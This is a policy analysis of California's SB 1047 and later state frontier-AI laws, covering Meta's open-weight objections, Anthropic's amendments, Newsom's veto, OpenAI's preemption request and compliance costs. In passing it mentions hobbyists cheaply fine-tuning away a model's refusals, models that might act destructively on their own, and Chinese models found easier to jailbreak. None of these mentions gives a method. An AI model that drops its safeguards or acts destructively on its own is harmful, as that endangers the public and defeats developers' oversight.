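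Some less noticed provisions were also harder on developers of open models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harms caused by modified copies could be traced to those copies, which is much easier for a company that keeps logs of its customers' requests. The final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability under the bill to the people who used their models. Meta therefore could not have made whoever downloaded Llama accept that liability as a condition of the license.

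On the shutdown duty, by contrast, opponents kept repeating a complaint after legislators had addressed it. The May coalition objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models. The bill then exempted some licensed copies, but in convoluted language that the California Chamber of Commerce called unnecessarily hard to interpret. The June amendments replaced this exemption with a simpler rule that limited the duty to copies and modified versions the developer controlled. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this a special exemption for open models and worried that nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

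### Was the extra burden unfair?

Understanding AI compared Meta to a truck manufacturer. Someone can make a bomb by filling a truck with fertilizer and diesel fuel, but requiring manufacturers to certify that nobody would do so might end the sale of trucks. A future Llama model might likewise help one person carry out a $500 million cyberattack while helping thousands of others find and fix weaknesses in their software. It was unclear whether Meta could cite those benefits as a defense in court.

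Supporters replied that the burden was heavier because the danger was greater. Mowshowitz said that if SB 1047 stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." He also argued that a developer whose carelessness contributed to a catastrophe would face ruinous lawsuits under existing law. This second point weakens Meta's claim that SB 1047 would have introduced a new and intolerable liability, but doesn't fully refute it, because the bill gave the attorney general a clear right to sue and stated that the developer's duty extended to modified copies.

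The two sides mostly disagreed about how dangerous the next models would be, and in 2024 there was little evidence to settle the question. Publishing a model's weights would be reckless if, with its safeguards removed, it could give a novice serious help with a pandemic virus. But if it could help no more than a search engine and a chemistry student, the bill's duties would have cost Meta money without making anyone safer, and its lawyers might have blocked a useful release out of caution.

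The bill also did not cover any model that Meta had published. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the bill's threshold. The objection concerned the next generation of models, which could easily have exceeded the threshold. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, stated the objection fairly, conceding that the bill would ban no existing open model but predicting a gradual "phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

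### What the amendments changed

The rule for fine-tuned models went through three versions. Before the June committee hearing, a model stopped counting as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. The June amendments replaced that percentage with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum.

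The $10 million minimum protected people who fine-tune models, as Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors. It had no effect at 2024 prices, because the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already cost roughly $30 million to reach, but it would have mattered as computing became cheaper. The minimum did not help Meta, which remained responsible for smaller fine-tuning jobs on its models, as both Calvin and Mowshowitz read the bill.

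The bill's wording was less clear than they suggested. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude a copy whose refusals a hobbyist had removed for a few hundred dollars, the case that worried Meta. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Meta could not safely have relied on it. Other clauses required developers to test for the effects of any later modification, including the removal of safeguards, and the bill counted a harm if the original model had "materially enabled" it.

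Two other August changes helped Meta more. One replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Courts that apply a duty of reasonable care commonly weigh an activity's usefulness against its risks, so Meta would have had a better chance of defending a release by pointing to its benefits. The other added the word "materially." In Calvin's example, an attacker modifies an open model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model made no real difference.

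Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) dismissed the August amendments as "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for open-source developers. His criticism is too harsh on the new standard of care but about right on fine-tuning. The amendments weakened Meta's objection without removing it. Meta would still have had to answer for cheap modifications it could not prevent, but only if it had been careless and its model had contributed materially to a catastrophe. This was still the best objection any large company made to the bill, because it concerned a real burden in a particular provision and didn't depend on a belief that Congress was about to act.

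### Stoica's forecast about China

In August 2024, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a cofounder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to Chatbot Arena, a ranking method he had helped devise in which people compare answers from two unnamed models. Databricks had released its own open model that spring, so Stoica had a commercial interest in the outcome.

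Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese open models still overtook American ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five months after Stoica's forecast, and it outperformed the Llama models then available. Fortune (2025) reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told a conference that October that powerful open models were "really China's game right now." Midha, whose firm had wanted the veto a year earlier, made exceptions for the French company Mistral and a few small American models.

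Chinese models have kept their lead among open models. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed to a few percentage points in 2025, and that two new Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had narrowed it further. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how far open models trailed the best publicly available closed ones. As of December 3, he put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six.

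This doesn't prove Stoica wrong, because he predicted what would happen if SB 1047 passed, and it never became law. But it shows that China could take the lead without the bill, so the Chinese lead isn't proof of what state regulation does. The forecast was also less bold than it sounded, since Chinese developers already held three of the top six places when Stoica made it.

If SB 1047 had become law, American companies might have published fewer of their best models and fallen further behind. A ranking cannot show whether this would have happened. A better test would compare similar developers in places with and without such a law, but the American frontier developers all sell in California, so there is no obvious comparison group.

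DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. That figure excludes research and earlier experiments, but it is a small fraction of SB 1047's $100 million threshold. An American company could have trained and published a model like R1 without becoming subject to the bill's duties for covered models, so the threat of those duties is a poor explanation for why no American company did so first.

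### Meta's later decisions about its own weights

Meta's own choices are a more likely part of the explanation. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), which it had promised in Seoul, Meta committed to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk of catastrophic cyberattacks or of chemical or biological attacks. It also committed not to release a model in the next category down, "high" risk, until it had reduced the danger. This is close to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But under its own framework, Meta decides which category a model belongs in, and no attorney general can sue if it decides badly.

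Meta was still publishing model weights in April 2025, when it released two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that openness made AI safer, but in July 2025 he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

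In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, and kept the weights private. It said it hoped to open later versions. California's SB 53 was in force by then, but it does not make developers liable for what other people do to a published model, so the liability Sherman warned about in 2024 cannot explain the decision. Meta may have been concerned about safety, or it may have wanted to stop competitors from copying a very expensive investment for free.

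## Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Anthropic also thought SB 1047 was badly drafted, but unlike Meta it sent legislators a list of changes and offered to support the bill if they adopted them. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* called Anthropic the first major developer of generative AI to publicly signal that it would work with Senator Wiener. The company set out its position in two letters. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on July 23, 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21, the day Jason Kwon sent OpenAI's letter opposing the bill.

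### The July letter: liability instead of early enforcement

In Anthropic's July letter (Anthropic, 2024), Dempsey wrote that models would probably soon be able to help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act destructively on their own, and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. He accepted that frontier developers should have a safety framework, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work, which he called the bill's "safety core."

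Dempsey's main objection was that the version then before the committee let the attorney general seek large penalties for an inadequate framework even if no harm had occurred. He thought nobody yet knew what an adequate framework was. Anthropic had written the industry's first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, less than a year earlier. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Dempsey argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong precautions.

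Anthropic proposed a "deterrence model" instead. Any company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety framework, but could decide what to put in it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if the developer failed to write, publish or follow its framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If shortcomings in the framework materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

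Anthropic sells AI models, so accepting responsibility for other people's misuse of them was a real concession. Dempsey pointed out that courts do not blame the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent this. But he argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. Meta feared this kind of responsibility. Anthropic could accept it more easily because it does not publish its models' weights and can cut off customers who misuse the models.

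Liability is a limited deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it has. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. The developer could pay for little more than 1 percent of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it no more than if the catastrophe cost $5 billion. Regulators address the same problem in nuclear power by penalizing unsafe practices before an accident. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developer's precautions. Anthropic did not ask for compulsory insurance in July, though Amodei listed insurance regulation among several possible incentives in August.

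### Which amendments Wiener accepted

Wiener announced his amendments on August 15. He acknowledged that they did "not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but said he had accepted several very reasonable ones, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The table compares the main requests in the July letter with the final text published by the California Legislature, and draws on Calvin's overview of the amendments.

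| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over its work on guidance, audits and thresholds, and the Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly adopted: civil penalties required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation |
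| Consider the quality of a developer's safety framework when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Not adopted |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the safety framework, and only direct employees | Mostly not adopted: contractors no longer needed their own internal reporting systems, but their workers kept their protection |
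| Remove the identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: the $10 million minimum, without the percentage |
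| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" | Not adopted |

Some press reports overstated the change and Anthropic's role in it. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The attorney general could still seek court orders at that stage, though not most civil penalties. Startups and larger companies had also complained about the pricing rules, according to Calvin, and Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state had a massive budget deficit. That gave him good reason to drop the new agency regardless of Anthropic's view. The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is the clause on reasonable care, which put the central idea of Dempsey's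 letter into the bill.

The final bill was weaker than Anthropic had proposed in one respect. Dempsey wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that published no framework or lied about its framework, but under the final text such a developer usually risked only a court order.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Vox that Anthropic was trying to "gut" the proposed state regulator. He said that preventing enforcement until after a catastrophe was like banning the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. The comparison is fair as a complaint about waiting for people to die before acting, but SB 1047 was never close to drug regulation. No version of the bill would have made developers wait for a regulator's approval, and drug regulators have had decades to work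 out how to run a trial.

*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* makes the criticism in more detail. It argues that the power to sue over a grossly inadequate testing plan was the bill's main way of preventing catastrophes, and questions whether courts, which have no experts of their own, would judge a framework better than the proposed agency would. It also concedes that the same power could impose unjustified costs, and reaches no firm conclusion on whether the original bill would do more good than harm. Wiener kept court orders, so much of the preventive power survived, though in most cases without a fine to back it.

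The author was right to single out the request on whistleblowers. Under Anthropic's amendment, the bill would not have protected an employee who told the attorney general that they believed a model could help build a biological weapon, if the company was following its own framework. Dempsey worried that spurious complaints would leak intellectual property. But Wiener was right to refuse the request, because Anthropic also wanted each company to decide what its framework contained, so employees would have lost protection just when they thought the framework itself was inadequate.

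Anthropic's timing is also hard to defend. Amodei expected that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years and that the field might be ready for more prescriptive rules in two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules. A commenter on the post argued that a state expecting powerful AI that soon should start building its administration now, because creating new public bodies takes years. Anthropic's best answer is that an inexperienced agency could lock the industry into poor practices, but that risk is a better reason to limit an agency's powers at first than to have no agency.

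One defense of the amendments, whatever their individual merits, is that the stronger bill could not have become law. Wiener's remarks about lawmakers and the governor support this defense, and he told KQED that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said the changes loosened developers' legal liability but relayed a report that the bill's framework was still intact.

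### The August letter: "likely outweigh"

Amodei estimated that by August the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted. He wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

Amodei did not endorse the bill or ask Newsom to sign it. Groups that lobby in California advise people to state their support or request a signature in the subject line, apparently because the governor's staff sort letters that way. Dempsey had put "support if amended" in his subject line, but Amodei gave only the bill's number and Wiener's name. This was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes and said it "may or may not" if they made some. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, explicitly supported the bill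 a few days later, though he described it as a "tough call," Fortune (2024) reported.

Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill. It would make every large developer adopt a safety framework and be honest about it, when some still had no framework and others had vague ones. It would clarify that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. It would also give companies a reason to invest in the immature science of reducing these risks, because a court would look at the quality of their frameworks.

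Amodei's most detailed worry was about audits. The state agency's guidance on safety frameworks was not binding, but the agency would also write binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care." Auditors might well take their definition of reasonable care from the guidance, which could then become compulsory in practice. Amodei thought this would probably not happen, but that the wording allowed it. He also disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and repeated the complaints about whistleblowers, cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline. He expected the burdens to be manageable if the state implemented the bill judiciously.

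Amodei told the governor that the bill was feasible for companies like Anthropic. This is useful evidence about the cost of compliance, because Anthropic competed directly with OpenAI, was based in the same city and would have faced the same duties. It is weaker evidence about Meta's costs, since Anthropic did not publish its models' weights. Amodei also dismissed talk of leaving California as a negotiating tactic, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, Video Highlight's summary of a podcast interview.

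### The same premise as OpenAI, a different conclusion

Amodei conceded that catastrophic risks relate to national security and that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle them. But he feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time." He therefore wanted some framework with roughly the features he described, whether or not it was SB 1047.

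Kwon also preferred federal regulation and concluded that states should stay out. He and Amodei disagreed mainly about what to do without federal rules. Kwon compared SB 1047 with a good federal system, while Amodei compared it with the rules that existed. Amodei's comparison was more useful to a governor deciding whether to sign a bill in 2024, and his forecast about Congress has held up. Microsoft told KQED that it would prefer federal legislation but had not taken a side on the bill. Companies that preferred federal rules thus opposed SB 1047, stayed neutral or cautiously favored it.

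Amodei also had an answer to Kwon's worry that states would draw scarce experts away from federal agencies. He expected the US AI Safety Institute to publish guidance on national-security risks, based on its work with Anthropic and other companies, and suggested that California use it in its regulations. Many states can use the same guidance without hiring federal experts. SB 1047 already tied the state's guidance and audit rules to the institute's guidance.

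The arrangement had two limits. Published guidance cannot include classified information, so it would not have helped California check a developer's tests on nuclear weapons. No statute protected the institute, so a later administration could have changed or stopped its guidance. In that case, developers would still have had their duties under California law, but state officials would have had to work out more of the details themselves.

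Anthropic made one national-security argument for federal authority. Dempsey asked legislators to define critical harm so that it excluded military and intelligence operations in line with US national-security objectives. Developers would then not be liable when the government used force lawfully. He argued that the debate over military AI belongs at the federal level because the federal government is responsible for foreign and defense policy. This is much easier to defend than Kwon's position because it reserves only the government's own use of AI for federal control, rather than every danger serious enough to concern the military. Wiener did not add the exclusion, and the final bill made an exception only where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

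Neither Dempsey nor Amodei mentioned China or used the patchwork argument. Dempsey wrote that Anthropic was proud to contribute to America's competitive edge in AI, but he thought the amended bill need not harm that edge. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 a year later, it said it preferred federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations," but it was again unwilling to wait for Washington.

### Anthropic's own interests

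Anthropic stood to gain from the version of the bill it described. It already had a safety framework, so a requirement to write one would have added little to its work, while rivals without one would have had to create one. Sharing liability for misuse would have been harder on Meta, which could not monitor the people who downloaded its models. Several of Anthropic's other requests would have reduced its exposure, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents and narrower protection for whistleblowers.

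Anthropic also asked to drop the bill's checks on cloud customers. The checks would have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters, such as Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic. Dempsey said the checks duplicated existing federal requirements, but this was inaccurate. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but had not made it final. Nothing in the letters suggests that Anthropic was acting for its investors.

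Some critics thought Anthropic was working against the bill through other channels. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, another LessWrong post, complained that the company had recently joined TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047. Companies often disagree with associations they belong to, and Anthropic stated its own view to the governor. But members' dues help pay for an association's lobbying even when the members disagree with it, and a legislator who heard from both Anthropic and TechNet could reasonably have wondered how much Anthropic wanted the bill to pass.

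Self-interest does not fully explain Anthropic's letters. Anthropic could have joined OpenAI and Meta in opposing the bill if it only wanted to avoid regulation, and it had little reason to ask for weaker enforcement if it only wanted to burden its rivals. It asked for a law it could accept, which is consistent both with taking the risks seriously and with wanting to appear to do so.

Dempsey had hoped a narrower bill would attract wider support, but few of the bill's industry opponents changed their minds. A coalition of trade associations and think tanks urged a veto, calling the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the amendments, according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who runs an AI investment fund, told KQED that "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill." He thought the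 state should regulate concrete risks from particular applications of AI, not hypothetical risks from the technology itself. Newsom vetoed the bill for similar reasons.

### What Newsom accepted and rejected

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the technology industry's lobbying campaign before the veto as intense. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of the risk they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security."

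The governor had a point, because state officials could not have removed the bill's $100 million minimum, and DeepSeek's R1 soon showed that a very capable model could fall far below it. Still, new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models, which is a good reason to regulate them first. A bill that also covered small models would have regulated many of the startups that opponents said they wanted to protect.

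Newsom's other complaint about the bill's scope was weaker. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. But the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm from the model as a whole. Using a covered model to answer a shop's customer emails would have created no duties for the shop and no extra ones for the developer. Newsom was right only in that a developer would have had to write a protocol and pay for audits even if its model turned out to be harmless.

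Newsom agreed with the companies that regulation should not needlessly hold back a young technology. Like Amodei, he also wanted it to be adaptable. But Amodei thought the bill's safety frameworks, which companies would write and revise themselves, largely provided this flexibility. Newsom did not discuss the frameworks in detail.

Newsom rejected the broad form of the national-security argument, writing that he disagreed with anyone who said California had no role "in regulating potential national security implications of this technology." He said "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence and science. This was much closer to Amodei's position than to Kwon's, although Newsom named neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. It is also hard to reconcile with the patchwork argument, which he did not mention. He did not mention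 China or open-weight models either, so his stated reasons do not include Meta's best objection.

Newsom also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for proactive safeguards. If he meant this, the limits on early enforcement that Anthropic had sought did not address his main concern. The provisions that Wiener had removed at Anthropic's request would not have addressed the objection about small models either. However, a veto message is a political document and may omit some of a governor's reasons. The bill's supporters blamed the veto on the industry's influence.

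Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance and his own administration's study of threats to critical infrastructure as examples of the evidence-based work he wanted. Neither placed any duty on developers. SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he asked for by requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic capabilities and record the results. Amodei had made a similar argument to Newsom five weeks earlier, and Newsom did not answer it.

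Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These criticisms are compatible, since a law can be too strict with harmless large models and do nothing about dangerous small ones. Wiener was more persuasive in complaining that the governor's office had not raised its objections while legislators could still amend the bill. He also said that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers." President Biden's executive order, then still in force, required the largest developers to report their safety tests but did not stop them from releasing a dangerous model.

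Senator Scott Wiener welcomed Governor Newsom's agreement that California had a role to play. After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, made up of academics and other experts. Wiener's office later cited the group when arguing for SB 53.

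## OpenAI's 2025 White House submission: the claim that state laws help China

Jason Kwon mentioned China only briefly when he wrote against SB 1047 in August 2024, but by the following March it was central to OpenAI's case. President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan in his first week back in office, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in it. The office received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. OpenAI (2025) sent a fifteen-page submission on March 13, signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier, and Lehane cited it as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing."

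Lehane listed four strategic advantages that he thought China had. Its government could quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. It could press its AI systems on countries that needed Chinese infrastructure funds. Its developers could train on copyrighted material that American companies might have to avoid. And it could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states, because state laws were easier to enforce against domestic companies and might burden them enough to harm competitiveness and national security. Regulatory arbitrage usually means moving a business to wherever the rules are lightest, but Lehane meant that American companies would be at a disadvantage. He did not estimate what any state law would cost or how long it would delay a model.

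### The exchange OpenAI proposed

Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and give companies one point of contact with the national-security agencies. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about their models' risks and capabilities, and could test them on secure federal premises. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. His only example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

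Parts of this plan met a real need, because no state can give a developer classified information about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers. Kwon's better arguments in 2024 had concerned that kind of expertise. But Lehane described participation as "purely voluntary and optional," and named no test that a participating company would have to run or pass. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that the framework would set no rules, and that the administration had already gutted the AI Safety Institute through mass firings. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane endorsed the principle that developers should follow common-sense safety standards and be held accountable when they don't, but under his plan a company could gain protection from state liability without accepting any federal standard that carried a penalty.

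The plan was clever in one respect, because it would have protected only the companies that participated. The others would have remained subject to state law, which would have given them a reason to cooperate with federal testers. This could have been a good arrangement for the public if companies had needed to meet a serious minimum standard to join. California, New York and Illinois later offered developers a version with such a minimum. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer can meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard instead, if that standard is substantially equivalent.

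It is unclear how much state law Lehane wanted to override. He presented the plan as relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, most of which were unrelated to catastrophic risk, but his preemption clause mentioned only frontier model security. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to the request, said that federal preemption could eliminate the pending bills "instantly," but the clause as Lehane wrote it would have left most of them in place.

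Lehane conceded in a footnote that "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress," so the White House could only recommend preemption, the most valuable part of OpenAI's proposal.

The footnote attracted attention nine months later, when Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order on state AI laws. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that challengers would cite the footnote as an admission by one of the order's main beneficiaries. They might, but a court would decide the question from the Constitution and federal statutes and would not need OpenAI's opinion. The order Trump signed three days later also contained no claim to preempt state laws. The footnote is better evidence that OpenAI knew a president could not remove state laws on his own.

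### What Google and Anthropic asked for

Google also filed on March 13. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models," calling this "properly a federal prerogative." That wording is broader than OpenAI's. A state privacy law that limits the data companies can train on affects frontier models, even though it has nothing to do with their security. Google did not offer developers' cooperation in return for preemption, though it recommended elsewhere that government and industry work together on protocols for national-security risks.

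Google's first reason was the patchwork argument, that fragmented rules would slow AI development. Its second was a one-sentence version of the national-security argument, that America could lose a global competition. Google did not claim in that passage that state laws would help China.

Anthropic (2025) had filed a week earlier and did not mention state AI laws or preemption. It was as eager as OpenAI to keep the United States ahead of China. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports, much stronger security at American AI laboratories, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. It also asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to require developers to test for critical national-security risks if evidence showed such risks existed. OpenAI's submission did not propose mandatory testing, even conditionally.

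Anthropic's silence about the states is weak evidence of what it thought. SB 53 had been before the California legislature since January, so the company could have defended or criticized it. But it was writing to an administration that disliked AI regulation, and it had good reason to avoid the subject whatever it thought of the bill. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the finished plan that summer, is more informative. It called strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development "crucial next steps" for securing American leadership. OpenAI, by contrast, had presented state safety rules as a threat to that leadership.

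Each company asked for things that suited its business. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, complained that Biden's export rules burdened American cloud providers. The chip controls Anthropic wanted would hold back Chinese competitors to Claude. OpenAI warned against building on DeepSeek's models, which were free alternatives to its own. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) makes a similar point about more recent lobbying, writing that the largest American developers have been warning about safety while low-priced open models from China cut into their business. The companies' arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check them carefully.

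### Do state laws bind Chinese developers?

The argument that state AI laws help China holds only if four things are true. The laws must bind American developers while leaving Chinese ones largely free, and complying must slow the American developers down. The delay must be long enough to change who leads in AI, and losing that lead must make Americans less safe.

As written, the laws also cover Chinese developers. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and does not mention the person's location. JD Supra expects California to apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with its other laws. New York's RAISE Act covers developers who make their models available in New York, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls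 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Lehane's claim, though, was about enforcement, and it was largely correct. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, argues that the law's wording could reach Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, but that New York's attorney general has no practical way to get records or collect a fine from a developer with no American presence. Alibaba and Baidu are not ideal examples, since both have long sold shares in New York. Enforcement is harder against smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, which have little in the United States for a state to seize.

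Some Chinese models also fall outside the laws. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below SB 53's computing threshold, although CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The threshold applies equally to American companies, but the leading American developers are the most likely to exceed it.

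The New York law has another gap for open-weight models. DWT explains that a company that only hosts someone else's model, or builds products on it, is not a frontier developer under the law. An American cloud company could therefore download a Chinese model and sell access to it in New York without being required to have a safety framework. The law might require one from the Chinese developer, but New York would have great difficulty making it comply.

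So the first premise is mostly true, but it is true of American law in general. A federal safety statute would also be hard to enforce against a lab in Hangzhou. The federal government has stronger tools than California, including sanctions and import bans, but it would mostly use them to keep a foreign model out, and they are poorly suited to making its developer run tests. If unequal enforcement is a good reason to reject state rules, it is also a reason to reject the federal licenses that Sam Altman asked for in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 plan avoided this problem only because it imposed no duties on anyone.

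China also regulates its own AI developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to keep the output consistent with "core socialist values." Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the country's internet regulator. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the process had taken months. California, New York and Illinois do not make developers wait for a regulator's approval.

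Chinese developers are not necessarily worse off overall. The Chinese rules are mainly about political content, and they cover services offered to the public in China but not research or services offered only abroad. They are likely to delay product launches more than the development of new models. Beijing can also ease its rules when it wants speed, and Lehane described DeepSeek as subsidized by the state. But he left these launch rules out of his comparison, which made regulation look like a burden only on American companies.

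### What compliance costs

SB 53 mostly requires large developers to produce documents. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. Amendments had already removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

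New York requires somewhat more. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours, file a statement of their ownership and contacts before deploying a model in the state, and pay a share of the costs of the office that supervises them. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. In both states, the main duties apply only to developers with at least about $500 million in annual revenue.

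Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer with $500 million in annual revenue hires 20 people to work full-time on complying with these laws, at $300,000 each per year. The team would cost $6 million a year, or 1.2 percent of revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the same team would cost 0.06 percent.

Published estimates are lower. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how much work it would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. If an employee costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, or $150 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $420,000. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to choose a method that understated its cost. The version he used included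 third-party audits. DWT's list of duties in the amended law omits these audits but includes the charge for the supervising office.

Asking chatbots is an unreliable way to estimate a law's cost, as the wide range suggests, but the official methods are not much better. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's executive order. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three trade groups replied that this was far too low, and the chief executive of a payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also cites a federal audit which found that one agency had underestimated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million. Still, even $815,500 is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million, and less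 than a seventh of the cost of the 20-person team in the example.

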